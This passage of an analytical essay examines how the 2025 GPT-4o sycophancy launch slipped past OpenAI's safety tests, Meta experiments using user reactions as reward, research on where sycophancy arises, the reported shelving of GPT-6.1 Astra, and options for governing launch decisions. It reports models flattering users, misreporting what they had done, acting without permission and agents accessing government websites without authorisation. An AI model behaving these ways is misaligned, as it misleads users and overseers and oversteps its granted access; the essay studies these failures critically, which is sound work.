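The distinction may also explain a disagreement about motives. Lambert reports that leading people who train model behaviour at several laboratories told him they don't consider user retention at all. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT's product team. Both can be true if the staff who train a model don't aim for retention but the staff who decide which model to release use it to choose.

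### Why the safety tests didn't stop the launch

The safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and it had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't reached the people who approved launches.

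A test for malicious use typically measures whether the model provides something dangerous when asked. A warm reply praising someone's impulsive decision would pass, because the person isn't malicious and the reply contains no dangerous instructions. A sycophancy test has to compare the reply with what the model would have told someone with a different opinion, or with a known correct answer.

OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed one in 2022, and that OpenAI had started its own but not finished it. Its monitoring after release had a similar gap. OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

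### Experiments with user feedback as a reward

OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of GPT-4o with and without the new reward, but Meta has published a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji, which about one message in a thousand received. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and a different weight on hearts. Each version received at least a million real prompts.

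| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain at a weight of 0.1 could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%, while the 28% gain at the higher weight is much more certain. The safety score fell by similar amounts in both versions. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model learned to give refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of its training data, but this barely helped, and they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

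The models learned to say goodbye because people often used a heart to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to somebody typing gibberish, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. OpenAI's HH had the opposite fault of prolonging conversations. What a model learns from user feedback evidently depends a lot on which reaction the developer counts.

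Han and colleagues also recommend using the heart model as a check before release. Across ten earlier versions that hadn't been directly optimised for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. That strong correlation may not hold for a model trained to raise the score, because training can produce answers, like the goodbyes, that score well for the wrong reason. They advise using the score only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, since it mainly captures a positive tone. For training, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer's helpfulness score is already high, which would make helpfulness a requirement instead of one more term in the sum.

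A later Meta project was more cautious with user reactions, even though engagement was its main goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight publicly released versions beat the existing model, by up to 8.8% on breadth of engagement and 19.4% on depth. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Nie and colleagues found user reactions too noisy for that role and ended up using only two, whether a person was likely to continue the conversation and whether they would press thumbs-up, to select examples for further training.

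If even a team that wants engagement doesn't trust raw reactions as its main reward, a team that wants accurate advice has less reason to. The Meta results also don't show whether users were better off, and a week is too short to see whether someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot.

Social media companies met the same problem earlier. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) describes how Facebook began in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. The company cut the weight on anger to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

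### How much sycophancy comes from feedback at all

User feedback may be a smaller cause of sycophancy than the GPT-4o episode suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. The three benchmarks measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, how often it agrees with the user's stated opinion, and how much it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table averages the results over the three models.

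| Share of sycophantic answers | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of example answers may matter more than people's preferences.

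This finding doesn't rule out OpenAI's thumbs-up reward as a cause of sycophancy. The open models learned from published preference datasets, and users' live ratings of answers to their own questions could have a stronger effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier work in which preference datasets rewarded answers that protect the user's self-image. But the finding is consistent with OpenAI's model remaining sycophantic after the rollback removed the new reward. A developer who fixes only the feedback signal should expect the supervised training data to remain a source of sycophancy.

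### What OpenAI promised and what it has done since

In May 2025, OpenAI said it would:

- treat behaviour such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some models before launch
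- improve its offline tests and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These improvements are evidence that OpenAI worked on the problem, but we can learn little from them about how the company now makes its decisions.

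The pressure from product metrics continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The evidence on blocking is better. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before staff can use it internally. This evaluation comes earlier than the launch decision that failed in 2025. In September 2026, the company also held back a finished model because of its behaviour.

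### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped the release over safety concerns. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the decision the same day.

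The improvement and the fault seem to have been closely related. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent to persist, but not by bypassing restrictions.

This looks like OpenAI keeping its promise of May 2025, since deception was on the list of behaviours that could block a launch. It was an easier case than GPT-4o in one respect, because the objection to GPT-6.1 Astra came with poor results on alignment tests, whereas the objection to GPT-4o was a feeling among testers. There are no published A/B results for Astra, so we don't know whether OpenAI had to overrule its users.

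The circumstances also favoured caution. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A company might well decide differently if the fault were subtler and came at a less sensitive time.

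### Ways to organise the launch decision

Companies can give safety staff a veto, limit how much certain metrics may worsen, write shared rules, or make one person responsible for the whole trade-off. The GPT-4o update is a useful test of each option.

| Arrangement | What it would have done in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Safety veto based on required tests | Allowed the launch, because no required test covered sycophancy |
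| Limit on sycophancy | Stopped the launch if OpenAI had measured it |
| Shared written rules | Little without a test, since OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy |
| One owner of the trade-off | Depended on whether the owner believed the testers or the numbers |

A veto is appropriate for harms that no amount of user satisfaction could justify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, does not give its Safety Advisory Group a veto. The group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group's influence therefore depends on leaders who are also responsible for growth.

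Wrongful vetoes also accumulate as tests are added, just as false positives do when classifiers are added. If a model has to pass ten independent tests and each wrongly fails an acceptable model 5% of the time, about 40% of acceptable models will fail at least one. A company that keeps adding tests needs to set all the pass marks together, or staff will start looking for reasons to ignore the tests.

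For milder or more frequent problems, a company can use a guardrail metric, a measurement that a new version may not worsen by more than a set amount. The product team can then choose the most popular version that stays within the limit. In 2025, OpenAI already used a similar process, testing versions for intelligence and safety and then choosing based largely on users' reactions, but it had no guardrail for the behaviour that popularity was likely to reward. A team should therefore measure flattery if it selects on approval, and dependence if it selects on time spent.

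Sycophancy has to be measured precisely enough to enforce a limit on it. If 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the team tests each version on 1,000 prompts, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Narrowing that to one point takes about 6,900 prompts per version. The limit also needs a fixed standard that doesn't move with each update. If every update may be one point worse than the last, five updates can add five points. Using GG as the standard would not have been enough, because a version that was no worse than GG would still have been too sycophantic.

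A guardrail that tests only whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a user's influence on a model can make the model less reliable if it also stops accepting good arguments. The team should also measure how often the model corrects a wrong answer when the user is right, and require that neither result gets worse.

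Written rules help the teams apply the same standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, gave annotators, testers and product staff the same rule against flattery. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is separate from the constitutions behind its classifiers, generally puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness when they conflict. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is. Lambert values such documents because outsiders can use them to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice, and he wants every leading laboratory to publish one. But the Model Spec didn't prevent the GPT-4o launch. Each rule needs a test that can delay a release, and a test for flattery could reasonably have started with the soggy cereal café example.

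When the tests pass but experienced testers object, someone still has to decide whether to launch. A single owner can weigh evidence that no formula covers, as Anthropic's leaders had to when they launched Fable 5 with most of biology blocked. The danger is that the owner will trust evidence just because it comes with a number. Lambert thinks this habit is central to how researchers and engineers work, and OpenAI explains its own mistake the same way.

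A company can make the choice easier by agreeing in advance how it will respond to objections. For example, if two expert testers independently describe the same fault, the company could delay the launch for a week while somebody builds a test for it. A week's delay would have harmed OpenAI far less than the rollback did. The person who makes the final decision should also not have a target for daily users, because they would then be judging a flattering model by a number that flattery tends to raise.
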